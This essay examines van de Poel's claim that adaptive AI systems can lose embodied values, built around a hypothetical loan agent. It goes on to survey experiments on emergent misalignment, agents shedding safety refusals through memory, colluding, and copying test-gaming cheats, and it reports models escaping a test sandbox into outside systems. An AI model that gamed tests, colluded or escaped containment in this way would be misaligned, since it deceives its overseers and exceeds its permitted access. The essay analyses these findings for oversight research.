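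We could instead define normal circumstances as those the designers had in mind at the start. The agent would then still be unfair, which seems correct. But after ten years, we might be judging it by how it would treat applicants who no longer exist. A better rule might be to accept changes in circumstances unless the agent caused them. The delivery workers would then be part of normal circumstances, and the disappearance of weekly-paid applicants would not make the agent fair.

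This rule is hard to use because the bank may not know why people stopped applying. But it still directs the bank to find out how the agent would treat the people who would apply if they expected fair treatment.

### Was the value ever there?

The agent that lost the value is the same agent that had it, because it does the same job under the same use plan, its later states develop out of its earlier ones, and its designers made it to change in this way. If learning produced a new agent, disembodying would be impossible, since the old agent would never have lost fairness and the new one would never have had it. But this would follow only because any change at all counted as a replacement, and nobody thinks that a bank gets a new agent each time a repayment arrives.

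A more serious objection starts from the designers' decision to let the agent learn, because the way an agent learns is also one of its designed properties. If the loan agent's way of learning was likely to make it unfair within a year, perhaps it never embodied fair treatment, and the low gap at the start was misleading. Disembodying would then just be poor initial design that took time to show.

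Van de Poel could reply that we normally judge a capacity at a particular time. A dike that will be too weak in eighty years can still protect people today. Similarly, the loan agent could treat people fairly in its first months, whatever happened later. His point about indeterminacy supports this reply. If the borrowers' early bad luck had fallen evenly on the two districts, the same agent, learning in the same way, might have stayed fair for years. It would be odd if luck that came later determined whether the agent was fair on the day the bank started using it.

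The objection is still right about agents whose decline was predictable. If the designers could have known that learning from repayments alone would make the agent unfair, they did a poor job, even though the agent embodied fairness for a while. Designers may succeed in designing an agent for a value but fail to design it to keep that value.

### Losing a value without gaining a disvalue

Suppose the gap reaches forty points. On van de Poel's account, the agent no longer embodies fair treatment, but it doesn't embody unfair treatment either. An agent has to meet every condition in the definition to embody a value or a disvalue, so failing one is enough to lose it. Learning can make an agent unfair, but for the agent to embody unfair treatment, a person must also have designed it to be unfair, which learning can't change. This is a new instance of the complaint in Klenk's *How Do Technological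 Artefacts Embody Moral Values?* (2020) that an account based on designers' intentions leaves too little room for values to change.

So on this account the loan agent, like a brick, embodies neither fairness nor unfairness. Van de Poel can add that the bank has a duty to redesign the agent, but the bank has that duty because of the agent's effects. It seems more accurate to say that the agent has become unfair.

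Swoboda and Lauwaert think about the agent's values differently, starting from Pitt's own idea that values rank options and guide decisions. Pitt could deny that a bridge has values because it ranks nothing, but an artificial agent chooses between options. The loan agent ranks weekly-paid applicants below others who are just as likely to repay. If a ranking that guides decisions is enough for a value, it should not matter whether designers or later learning produced the ranking, and an agent could acquire a disvalue as easily as it loses a value.

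This suggestion is less plausible as an account of what an agent *endorses*, since an agent can rank loan applications without having any attitude towards fairness. But we can remove the asymmetry without settling what the agent endorses, if we judge it by what it systematically does in proper use, as we could the recommender system that spreads untruth. By that standard, the agent embodied fair treatment when it was new and embodies unfair treatment now. Designers' intentions would still matter in deciding who is responsible for the change.

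### Are values things that a system can lose?

Talk of an agent losing a value suggests that the value was once in the agent. Johnson and Verdicchio reject the metaphor of embedding altogether and appeal instead to *co-production*, the idea that technology and society continually shape each other. On this view, people attribute values to a system because of how it affects things they care about, so values are not fixed things that designers can insert into code. People also keep reinterpreting those values, sometimes because of the technology itself.

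Johnson and Verdicchio give the example of the Iron Dome, Israel's anti-missile system, which its designers may intend to defend Israeli lives. They ask what happens to that value when Hamas finds a tactic that gets missiles past the system. The software hasn't changed, and it seems strange to say that Hamas removed a value from it. They conclude that the value was never in the software. They add that people attribute different values to the system, since some see it as a means of protection and others as a tool of hegemony.

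Van de Poel's definitions can account for the new tactic. If it is a rare exception, the Iron Dome still embodies the defense of lives but fails to realize it on that occasion. If the tactic becomes normal, the system is no longer conducive to the value and so no longer embodies it. Either way, the system has not disembodied the value, because it has not adapted itself. The same is true of the loan agent that stopped learning before the delivery workers applied. A system can stop embodying a value without any change to its software, because whether it is conducive to the value depends on its surroundings as well as its code.

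"Embody" also has a weaker meaning than Johnson and Verdicchio suppose. Swoboda and Lauwaert interpret the claim that a technology is value-laden to mean that its design gives us good reason to expect its effects to be in line with the value. They observe that philosophers who make this claim do not mean that values are literally inside the technology. The loan agent's design at first gave people good reason to expect fair effects, but after a year of learning it no longer did. We can describe this loss without supposing that a thing called fairness has left the machine.

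Van de Poel can also allow that values change. Kudina and van de Poel accept that technology and moral ideas shape each other. They hold that values have a dual nature, in that they both guide people in difficult situations and arise from people's practices with technology. *Understanding technology-induced value change* (van de Poel, 2022) gives the example of explainability, which people articulated as a value in response to machine learning systems that nobody could understand.

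The critique is harder to answer when it concerns who decides what a value requires. The bank set the five-point limit, and the people of Southside may never have accepted it. The limit may also change because of the agent. Loan officers who work with it for years could get used to a gap of eleven points and eventually call it fair. If such practices determined what fairness is, the agent would not have lost the value, because the officers' idea of fairness would have changed along with the agent's decisions.

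We can say that the agent no longer embodies fairness only if we judge it by a standard that doesn't simply follow from its own results. Van de Poel can do this because he distinguishes what people value from what is valuable. The officers may have changed their minds about fairness for good reasons, or they may only have got used to the agent's decisions. If they have only got used to the decisions, they are wrong to call them fair.

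## Experiments on whether AI systems keep the values they were trained for

In March 2016, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, an experiment in real-time machine learning, began posting racist and sexist messages on Twitter and denied the Holocaust. Ingram (2016) quoted the company's explanation: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate."

Many language models in use today do not learn in this way. Training adjusts a model's *weights*, the numerical settings that determine how it responds, and developers often fix these before release. The model can still behave differently from one day to the next, because its response also depends on its *context*, the text it is working from, which may include notes it saved during earlier tasks or the results of tools it has used. Developers may also replace the model with an updated version.

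An agent built around a model also includes memory and tools, so it can adapt while the model stays the same. Van de Poel's definition of disembodying requires the agent itself to adapt, so whether an experiment shows disembodying depends partly on who or what made the change.

### Further training by developers

Companies often fine-tune a finished model, meaning they train it further on a narrower task. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming answers that contained hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect the researchers called *emergent misalignment*. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model told users to electrocute themselves, recommended violence to people who wanted money fast, and favored wiping out humanity.

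A copy of the model trained on secure code did not change in this way. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a more revealing control, in which presenting the same flawed code as material for a security course removed most of the misalignment. One explanation is that the model treats bad answers as evidence about the kind of character who would give them, and then answers other questions as that character would. The paper also identifies a pattern of internal activity, present before fine-tuning, that is common to four unrelated kinds of training data. Blocking the pattern during fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced a rate of up to 45.4%.

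How often the effect occurs is less clear. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that the original rate of 20% came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters. They gave each model 240 unfinished sentences and compared copies trained on insecure code with copies trained on secure code. When one model was given "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", the copy trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code described making the person beg for their life at gunpoint.

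GPT-4o became misaligned again, but of the 12 open models, each trained twice, only two became misaligned both times and three more did once. Larger models were more susceptible. The misalignment tended to appear late, after the model had mostly learned to write insecure code. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have prevented it while preserving at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. Stopping early did not work for training on reckless medical advice, which made all 12 models misaligned before they had learned the task that well. But many of the test sentences concerned harm and safety, so part of the result may simply be that the models had learned what the researchers taught them.

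Other researchers doubt some of the measurements. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained one model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to undo the misalignment caused by the risky advice, and the model then resisted a second round of risky advice. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and they could misalign the model again.

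Domingues and colleagues ran a broader test with eight open models and 13 sets of training data. They measured eight kinds of bad behavior separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery, and left out test questions on the subject of the training. They also trained control copies on the same prompts with good answers. The controls hardly changed, so neither fine-tuning itself nor the test questions explain the effect. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could behave badly in different ways, so we cannot tell from a single rate which value a model has lost. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that the damage was uneven, and could partly predict it from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning.

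*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) examined 66 values from the documents in which developers describe how their models should behave, and found that training a model to follow one of these values changes its behavior on others. A developer who makes a model more honest therefore can't assume that its other values will stay the same.

Most of these experiments used data that targeted a value or its opposite. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tested more ordinary training, using 60,000 educational examples on chemistry. The models' scores for values fell, and their resistance to harmful requests fell much further. In one test, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. When the researchers mixed in 3,000 safety examples from the models' earlier training, the rate returned to about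 2% and most of the other losses disappeared.

The timing of the original training may also matter. In the same experiment, models exposed to the intended values from the beginning of their training still scored higher than the others on tests of values, although they were no better protected against harmful requests. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a finding that further fine-tuning quickly erases behavior learned in earlier fine-tuning, but that behavior learned in the initial training on text is far more robust.

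In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four base models through the usual stages of training. At the start, the models had learned to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. At many points during training, the researchers asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. The paper defines *drift magnitude* as the average probability of a stance at the end of a training stage minus the average at the start.

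In the first stage, models learn to imitate sample answers. When one Llama model learned from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and was close to its peak after 9% of the training. When the same model learned from Alpaca, a synthetic collection, it became more supportive of immigration instead, because most of the Alpaca samples were supportive, while most of those from WildChat were neutral.

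The next stage trains a model to prefer one of two answers to the same question, and it changed the models' stances less. Bhatia and colleagues call these changes minimal, which slightly understates them, since one method raised support on climate change by 0.27, not far below the 0.38 they consider large. Most of the changes were smaller, apparently because the paired answers in standard collections differ more in style than in values. The researchers then built 9,453 pairs of answers that took opposite sides. With these pairs, a method called DPO raised support for immigration by 0.53, while PPO, which penalizes a model for moving away from its starting point, had almost no effect. So a model may keep its stances because nothing in the new data opposes them, or because the training method limits change.

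Bhatia and colleagues use "value" to mean a position on a topic, whereas van de Poel uses it to mean something that people have reason to value. WildChat and Alpaca are also mainly datasets for teaching models to follow instructions. If training on WildChat makes a model neutral on immigration, that neutrality is a by-product, so on van de Poel's account the model does not embody it.

None of these experiments is a case of disembodying, because people changed the models, as when the vendor retrains the bank's loan agent. Some are still good evidence that a model can stop embodying a value. GPT-4o's developers had trained it to avoid harmful answers, and the copy trained on secure code largely kept avoiding them. The copy trained on thousands of secretly flawed programs gave harmful answers to ordinary questions, so it failed in normal circumstances, even though few companies would deliberately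 train a model that way.

The chemistry experiment did the reverse, with ordinary training and a test made up of harmful requests. But people who make such requests are part of the normal circumstances for a public chatbot, as burglars are for a lock. A company that trained a model on chemistry lessons and sold it without further tests could well be selling a less safe product than it started with.

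### Systems that change themselves

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that improve themselves through experience. After a task, such an agent uses what it did and the feedback it received to update its model, memory, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps it follows). The researchers used the term *misevolution* for cases where this process led to harmful outcomes that nobody had intended.

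Some systems update their own weights. In one method, called Absolute Zero, a model invents programming tasks and learns by solving them. All the models that Shao and colleagues tested gave fewer safe responses after training themselves, and the decline appeared even where the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. The researchers followed two models through 200 steps of Absolute Zero and saw safety decline gradually. An agent that operates a computer at first refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites, but it did neither after training itself on tasks chosen in response to its failures.

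The researchers started these processes but did not choose each new example, so it seems natural to say the systems adapted themselves. They may not all have had a value to lose, however. Some of the Absolute Zero models were base models, and if nobody had trained them to be safe, their safe answers were a by-product of the text they had learned from. The computer-using agent is a better candidate for disembodying. It refused harmful instructions before it adapted, and if its developers had trained it to refuse them, it embodied safety.

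Other agents kept their weights fixed and changed only their memory. One, built on the large programming model Qwen3-Coder-480B, spent three rounds solving ordinary software problems and saved the strategies it learned. Shao and colleagues then asked it to write harmful programs. It refused 99.4% of these requests without the saved strategies and 54.4% with them. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

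This comes close to what van de Poel described. The agent reliably refused at first, and the strategies came from its own work on normal tasks, not from an attacker. It became less safe by learning to do its job, which was helping with software. If its refusals resulted from its developers' training, it disembodied safety, at least to a considerable extent. However, the comparison was with an agent that had no memory, so it is unclear whether the strategies' content made the difference or any long text would have had a similar effect.

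Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references and to decide for itself partly restored its refusal rate, raising it to 66.9%. Additional safety training also partly restored an Absolute Zero model, raising its rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%.

Memory can also change behavior suddenly. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent every ten rounds. Its safety was stable until round 60 and then collapsed. A few rounds earlier, the agent had granted a customer an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it connected refunds with good ratings. In another experiment, the researchers wrote 40 misleading histories themselves and gave them to seven leading models. One history led a medical agent to recommend deep breathing to a person who had been shot. The models often behaved unsafely with these histories and never did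 in the same cases without them. This shows that a misleading history can undermine good behavior, but the experiment did not measure how often agents acquire one on their own.

The results about tools are weaker evidence of drift. In 25 test cases, agents wrote a tool for one task and reused it in a situation where security mattered, and on average 65.5% of the attempts were unsafe. The researchers also hid malicious code in tools from public sources, and agents accepted nearly all of them. But the same agents had not handled such tools safely at an earlier stage, so the problem may be poor initial design, as with the loan agent that was unfair from the start.

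The workflow experiment did include a comparison. After an automatic method improved the steps by which a model wrote programs, refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow generated three answers and combined them, and the combining step tended to favor the most detailed one, which could also be the most harmful. The system could therefore become more dangerous even if no single answer became worse. However, the original system refused only about a third of harmful requests, so it hardly embodied safety to begin with.

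Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, made it easier to tell whether the original behavior came from training, because they included an untrained model in the comparison. They used two methods to train copies of a small Qwen model to use a programming tool on mathematics problems. Using the tool cost more than reasoning without it, but made correct answers to hard problems more likely. The agents then worked through easy problems, where they could usually succeed without the tool, and kept a record of their decisions and rewards. After each round, the researchers tested them on hard problems:

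| Model | Tool use at first | Tool use after five rounds | Accuracy at first | Accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the additional training | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Trained with DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Trained with GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |

The training raised tool use by 12 to 14 percentage points, so it plausibly explains part of the trained models' initial behavior. After five rounds, this advantage shrank to about four points for one method and reversed for the other. The weights did not change, because the agents learned only from the record in their context.

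Tool use matters for reliability, but it is not a moral value. The experiment also gave the agents a misleading sample of problems. A person who had seen five easy problems might put the calculator away too, but would probably take it out again for a hard one. The agents often did not, which is a reason to doubt their reliability wherever easy and hard tasks come in uneven runs.

### Agents with a lasting memory

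*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent becomes less safe merely by accumulating ordinary records, even if nobody rewards it for bad behavior. In the first experiment, an email agent worked through 1,867 messages from an employee of Enron, the American energy company, as the company approached collapse. Violations such as leaks of private information increased over time for agents both with and without memory, because the emails had become more numerous and more sensitive. As with the loan agent that met a new kind of applicant, the agent appeared to have changed when its circumstances had.

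To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers stopped the agent at regular intervals, froze its memory and gave it the same 40 test messages each time. They counted an unsafe response as a violation only if the unsafe content came from the memory and the agent responded safely without it. In simulations of a medical practice and a university registrar's office, violations rose to 30–50% of test messages for the memory designs that searched old records most widely, but stayed at about 10–20% for a design that relied on recent records. In one type of failure, the agent answered a diabetic patient with details from another diabetic patient's file.

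These rates do not measure how often such violations happen in practice, because the researchers selected messages that had caused trouble for at least one design in a pilot run. On randomly chosen messages, the rates were lower but also rose over time.

It is also doubtful that the agents embodied confidentiality at the start. An agent with an empty memory has no other patient's file to leak, so its good initial record is little evidence that it did. Perhaps its design was never adequate for keeping patients' details apart, and the flaw only became visible once its memory held more than one patient's details.

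A second experiment avoids this difficulty. Al-Tawaha and colleagues gave agents that assist software developers 20 tasks in which they might expose passwords or similar secrets. The secrets were there from the start, and only the amount of harmless, unrelated text in the agents' memories grew. Exposures became more frequent in all seven combinations of model and platform the researchers tested. With GPT-5.4, the rate reached 10% on one platform and 30% on another. No agent ever pointed out that its actions were unsafe.

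Here the agents became more likely to do harm even though their opportunity to do it stayed the same. The tasks were realistic, no one attacked the agents, and their weights were fixed. This supports van de Poel's claim that an agent can become less conducive to a value as it adapts to normal use. But with only 20 tasks, a rate of 10% is two failures, and an agent that still protects secrets in most cases may not have lost the value altogether. Whether it has depends on how much protection we require, as with the bank's five-point limit.

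Memories of a user's preferences can also distort an agent's choices in unrelated tasks. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), Dabas, Jeong and colleagues tested eight models on 105 scenarios in which stored information about traits such as impatience or thrift was irrelevant to the task. The information still influenced the settings the models chose for their tools. Rates of degraded settings ranged from 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 when the memories were neutral. The researchers had repeatedly refined the scenarios as a stress test, so these rates are probably higher than in everyday use. Such an agent has adapted to its user as intended, but has become worse at judging when the adaptation is appropriate.

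An agent that saves notes seems to adapt even when the model it runs on, whose weights are fixed, does not. The notes come from the agent's own activity, persist from one task to the next and affect what it does later, so they belong to the agent and are not just part of its circumstances, much as a repayment record belongs to the loan agent. This kind of change may be easier to reverse than a change in the weights, since deleting the notes restores the earlier agent, but it also removes anything useful the agent had learned.

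### Agents that learn from one another

Agents increasingly work in teams and can see what the others have done. Han and colleagues trained agents not to collude, then had eight of them play a game in which each could collude or refuse. If enough agents colluded, each colluder's capital grew by 20%. If too few did, the colluders lost 20%. Agents that refused kept what they had. When collusion needed at least four agents to succeed, one training method at first reduced the collusion rate from 76.8% to 57.1%, and the other reduced it to 35.7%.

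The agents then saw everyone's choices and the results, and played again. Over three rounds, collusion increased when it required only two or four agents, because early successes encouraged the rest. When it required six or eight, early failures discouraged them, and collusion often fell almost to zero. Experience can therefore move agents toward or away from what their designers wanted. But agents that stop colluding only because it loses money would presumably start again if it became profitable, so their restraint is not evidence that they embody honesty or fairness.

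Han and colleagues also found a case where trained behavior lasted. Eight agents bargained over a number for six rounds, and each had to push it either up or down. As the rounds went on, untrained models more often proposed no change or a change in the wrong direction, while a model trained to keep to its role seldom did so in any round. The result shows that group pressure does not always undo training, though keeping to a bargaining role is not much of a moral value.

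The largest of these studies, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), examines cheating in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models, all with fixed weights. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions prohibited writing code just to satisfy particular tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. An honest agent could report the faulty test or submit a correct program that failed it.

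Most of the experiments used the model gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could open a shared record of their teammates' programs, which showed whether the automatic check had accepted each one. When the record contained a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

Marking an earlier cheat as rejected made agents less likely to copy it, but many still cheated. Adding a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated. Vaid suggests that acceptance acts as permission, and that the record also shows agents how to pass a test that no honest program can pass.

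Warnings from honest agents were more effective if they came early. When a teammate warned the others about a cheat that had no label, 20% of the agents cheated, compared with 82% after the same warning about a cheat that was already accepted.

Vaid also tested whether cheating spreads through larger groups, using 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbors. Vaid planted a single agent that cheated in every round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often cheating begins in real teams, although faulty tests do occur in ordinary software work.

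The teams also needed less encouragement to cheat than the main result suggests. In one experiment with live teammates, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had anything to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions stating that the check accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 agents that read that sentence while working alone, 30 cheated. If such harmless information is enough to make many agents break a rule, it is doubtful that this model embodied respect for the rule in the first place.

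Claude Opus 5.5 is a better candidate. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so the influence that changed the other models' behavior did not change its own. However, Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

Even where good behavior disappeared, it is not obvious that any individual agent had disembodied a value. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation (70%, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record). But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% if the first agent had seen a cheat and 32% if it had seen an empty record. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second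 problem. The influence mostly lasted only while the cheat, or the conversation about it, remained in an agent's context.

It seems more accurate to say that the team adapted. Its shared record changed as its members worked, and once the record contained an accepted cheat, the team as a whole no longer produced honest work. Van de Poel's later definition, which covers whole AI systems, allows for this. A team could therefore disembody a value even if each member would still behave as before when working alone.

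## Monitoring and redesigning AI systems in use

If a system can lose a value after its designers have finished, no inspection before release can guarantee that it will keep that value. Van de Poel therefore concluded in 2020 that people should monitor which values an AI system realizes in practice and keep redesigning the system for as long as they use it.

Van de Poel also suggested narrower measures. Designers can restrict how an agent adapts. For instance, they could let the loan agent learn how much weight to give debts but stop it from considering how often applicants get paid. They can make some technical norms unchangeable, so that learning cannot remove these rules from the code. They can also let agents do some of the monitoring and step in when something goes wrong. But van de Poel wanted people to stay in charge, because he doubted that the agents of the time had enough moral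 ability for the job.

He noticed something of a paradox here. AI systems need less human help than older technology to do their work, yet keeping the right values in them takes continual human oversight. Both can be true because doing the work and checking its fairness are different jobs. The loan agent can assess applications by itself, but the bank can't rely on it to detect that it has become unfair. Automation may even create some of the need for oversight, because the agent replaced loan officers who met weekly-paid applicants every day and might have realized that the bank was turning down good customers. A bank that bought the agent to reduce staff costs will also be tempted to spend less on people to check it.

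### Three feedback loops

Monitoring is useful only if people know what to change when the realized value differs from the intended one. Van de Poel describes three feedback loops, which lead back to the system's use, its design or the values its designers intended.

- **Use.** If the system embodies the intended value but people use it badly, they can change how they use it and leave the design alone. When bank staff enter false incomes for Southside applicants, the bank has to deal with the staff.
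- **Design.** If the system doesn't embody the intended value, better use will not be enough. An agent that has learned to mark down weekly-paid applicants will be unfair however honestly the staff fill in the forms, so engineers have to change it.
- **Intended values.** Sometimes the harm concerns a value that nobody had considered. Van de Poel's example is an AI system that unexpectedly discriminates. Its designers may have to add fair treatment or freedom from bias to the values they design for.

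Any of the three kinds of problem could cause an eleven-point gap in approval rates, so the bank has to find the cause before it knows which loop to follow. Following the wrong loop could make things worse. If the bank retrained a sound agent to compensate for false incomes, the agent would start to favor Southside applicants as soon as the staff behaved honestly.

Umbrello and van de Poel (2021) built this kind of correction into value sensitive design, the method of bringing moral values into the design process early. They saw two difficulties with machine learning. People may not understand how a system learned what it has learned, and the system may disembody its values as it adapts. To address the second, they mainly proposed extending the method over the system's whole life, so that designers keep looking for unintended effects on values and redesign the system when they find them.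 They illustrated the approach with a contact-tracing app for COVID-19.

Under the extension, designers have to keep inspecting the product for longer and also ask again whom it affects and which values are at stake. The answers may differ from the first ones. A year after the loan agent's release, designers might need to add delivery workers to the list of people affected, and the bank could ask Southside residents whether they accept its five-point limit.

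### Meta-values

Most guidelines for AI concern what a system does, such as whether its decisions are fair. In the 2023 chapter, van de Poel argued that a system that adapts also needs constraints on how it changes. He called the values behind these constraints *meta-values*, and suggested monitorability, reversibility, adaptability, accountability and transparency.

Monitoring and redesign serve what Van de Poel called meaningful human control. The term comes from the debate about military drones, where it meant that a person with adequate information and enough time to reflect should decide whether to kill. Van de Poel applied it to a system's development over time. He argued that people should be able to see how the system is changing, understand why, and stop or undo the change.

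Understanding how an AI system has changed is different from understanding why it made a particular decision. The bank might be able to tell an applicant that the agent rejected her because she gets paid weekly. To correct the agent, the bank also needs to know that weekly pay started to count against people in the third month, after a handful of missed payments. Van de Poel thinks that when systems make important decisions, both the decisions and the changes in the system should be explainable.

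He suggests that a system could be made reversible by storing versions of itself, so that people can return to an earlier one, as they can with software updates. He does not require the system's consequences to be reversible, which would be unrealistic, since restoring an earlier version of a loan agent, for example, would not give people the loans they needed in the past.

It might not make the agent fair either:

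| Cause of the eleven-point gap | Would restoring last year's agent help? | What else has to change? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent learned from a few months of bad luck | Yes, but perhaps only for a while | The way it learns, or it may make the same mistake again |
| Applicants now include delivery workers with irregular incomes | No, because the old version can't assess them either | The design |
| Staff enter false incomes | No, because the agent is sound | The staff's behavior |
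| The designers never considered fairness | No, because no earlier version was fair | The intended values, and then the design |

Reversibility therefore helps much more with values that an agent has disembodied, which is the problem van de Poel had in mind, than with values lost in other ways.

Van de Poel wants designers to build meta-values into a system as hard constraints, so that the system can't disembody them. But a fixed rule can preserve a mistake, and the bank's five-point limit could become a mistake if people came to understand fairness differently. Van de Poel avoids this problem by leaving fairness and the prevention of harm out of the meta-values. He argues that what counts as fair or harmful depends on context and may change, whereas the ability to go back to an earlier version is useful under almost any conception of fairness or harm.

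This answer works better for reversibility than for accountability, since people disagree about whom a bank should answer to and for what. Meta-values can also conflict with ordinary values. To explain how the agent changed, the bank may have to keep the records the agent learned from, but protecting applicants' privacy may require deleting them.

An "unchangeable" rule could be one that the agent cannot alter by learning, or one that nobody can alter. Only the first kind is necessary to prevent disembodying. If engineers, but not the agent, could revise the five-point limit after a public review, learning could not erode it and people could still correct a mistake in it. Allowing such revisions also fits the rest of the chapter better, since van de Poel wants people to be able to intervene.

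Van de Poel thinks designers should sometimes give people more room to change a system than they are used to giving. Engineers often try to limit what people can do with a machine. Many chainsaws, for example, have a lock-out switch that the user must press together with the rear handle to move the chain, which makes it hard to saw off a hand by accident. Van de Poel accepts that this gain in safety is worth the loss of freedom. But he argues that AI systems should stay open to deliberate human changes, so that people can respond to surprises and adapt a system to their own values when their priorities differ from the designers'. He admits that this openness also makes misuse easier, and thinks designers have to weigh the benefits against that risk case by case.

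These measures would not prevent every unintended consequence. Van de Poel regards the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society, and would ask whether the experiment is acceptable rather than whether the technology is. An experiment that people can monitor and stop is better than one they can't. But the loan applicants never agreed to take part, and being able to stop the experiment later does not make up for that.

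### What monitoring can show

A realized value is evidence of an embodied one only if people used the system properly. The bank cannot tell from approval figures alone whether the agent is unfair or the staff are dishonest. It also needs to check how people used the agent, perhaps by comparing a sample of the incomes staff entered with payslips.

The figures are also noisy. Suppose that 400 comparable people apply from each district every month, and that the agent would on average approve 60% of them in Northside and 57% in Southside. The true gap is three points, well within the limit, but by chance the measured gap will be more than five points in over a quarter of the months. If the bank waits for a full year's figures, it will get a false alarm only about one time in forty. But if the agent becomes unfair in the second month, it may treat people unfairly for most of a year before anyone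 acts.

How long the bank should wait depends on whether a false alarm or a late one would be worse, and that is a value judgement of the kind Rudner found in science. So the bank has to make at least two such judgements, about how large a gap is unfair and how much evidence of unfairness it needs. Van de Poel wrote in 2020 of the values "we consider important as a society", but the bank or its vendor sets the alarm in the bank's software, and both have reasons to prefer one that seldom goes off.

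### The European Union's rules

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes some of these choices away from companies. Systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness are high-risk under the Act, as are many systems for hiring, education and public benefits. Companies that provide such systems must have a plan for *post-market monitoring*. They must collect and analyze data about a system's performance throughout its lifetime, check that it still meets the Act's requirements, and report serious incidents to the authorities. Organizations that use the systems must also monitor them and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority.

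One of the two rules specifically for systems that keep learning after sale requires developers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. The loan agent had this problem because its own rejections distorted the repayment records it learned from.

The other rule says that a high-risk system must be assessed before it reaches the market, and again if it changes substantially. A change that results from the system's learning does not count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and documented it for the first assessment. This gives providers a reason to state how far a system may adapt, much as van de Poel suggested. They can set such limits without predicting what the system will learn, but they might describe the planned changes so broadly that almost anything falls within them.

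As adopted, the Act would have applied these rules to lending systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, began to apply in August 2025. OpenAI (2026) explains in its Frontier Governance Framework how its practices fit the code of practice for these models. The framework covers risks including cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

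### Monitoring at OpenAI and Anthropic

The leading AI companies already do much of what van de Poel recommended, although they focus more on preventing severe harm than on values such as fairness. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes safeguards for the stages of research, use by employees and public release. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage. OpenAI monitors most uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools.

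The company tightened these rules after an incident in July, when models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a smaller incident on September 20, an agent in training exploited a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the work did not stop for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it looked for the cause.

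The human response was the slow part, which challenges the idea that keeping people in charge is enough, because people can control a system only if they can act as fast as it does. OpenAI's monitors now pause the work automatically if a model reaches the internet, and a central system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Control Room acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so the stop does not depend on each researcher's program. If Control Room fails, the output of the most capable research models also stops.

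This resembles the unchangeable technical norms that van de Poel proposed, because the mechanism is outside the model and further training does not remove it. But such a norm is only as secure as the barrier around it. OpenAI uses its own models to attack the barriers and find weaknesses, and does not claim that they are impossible to breach.

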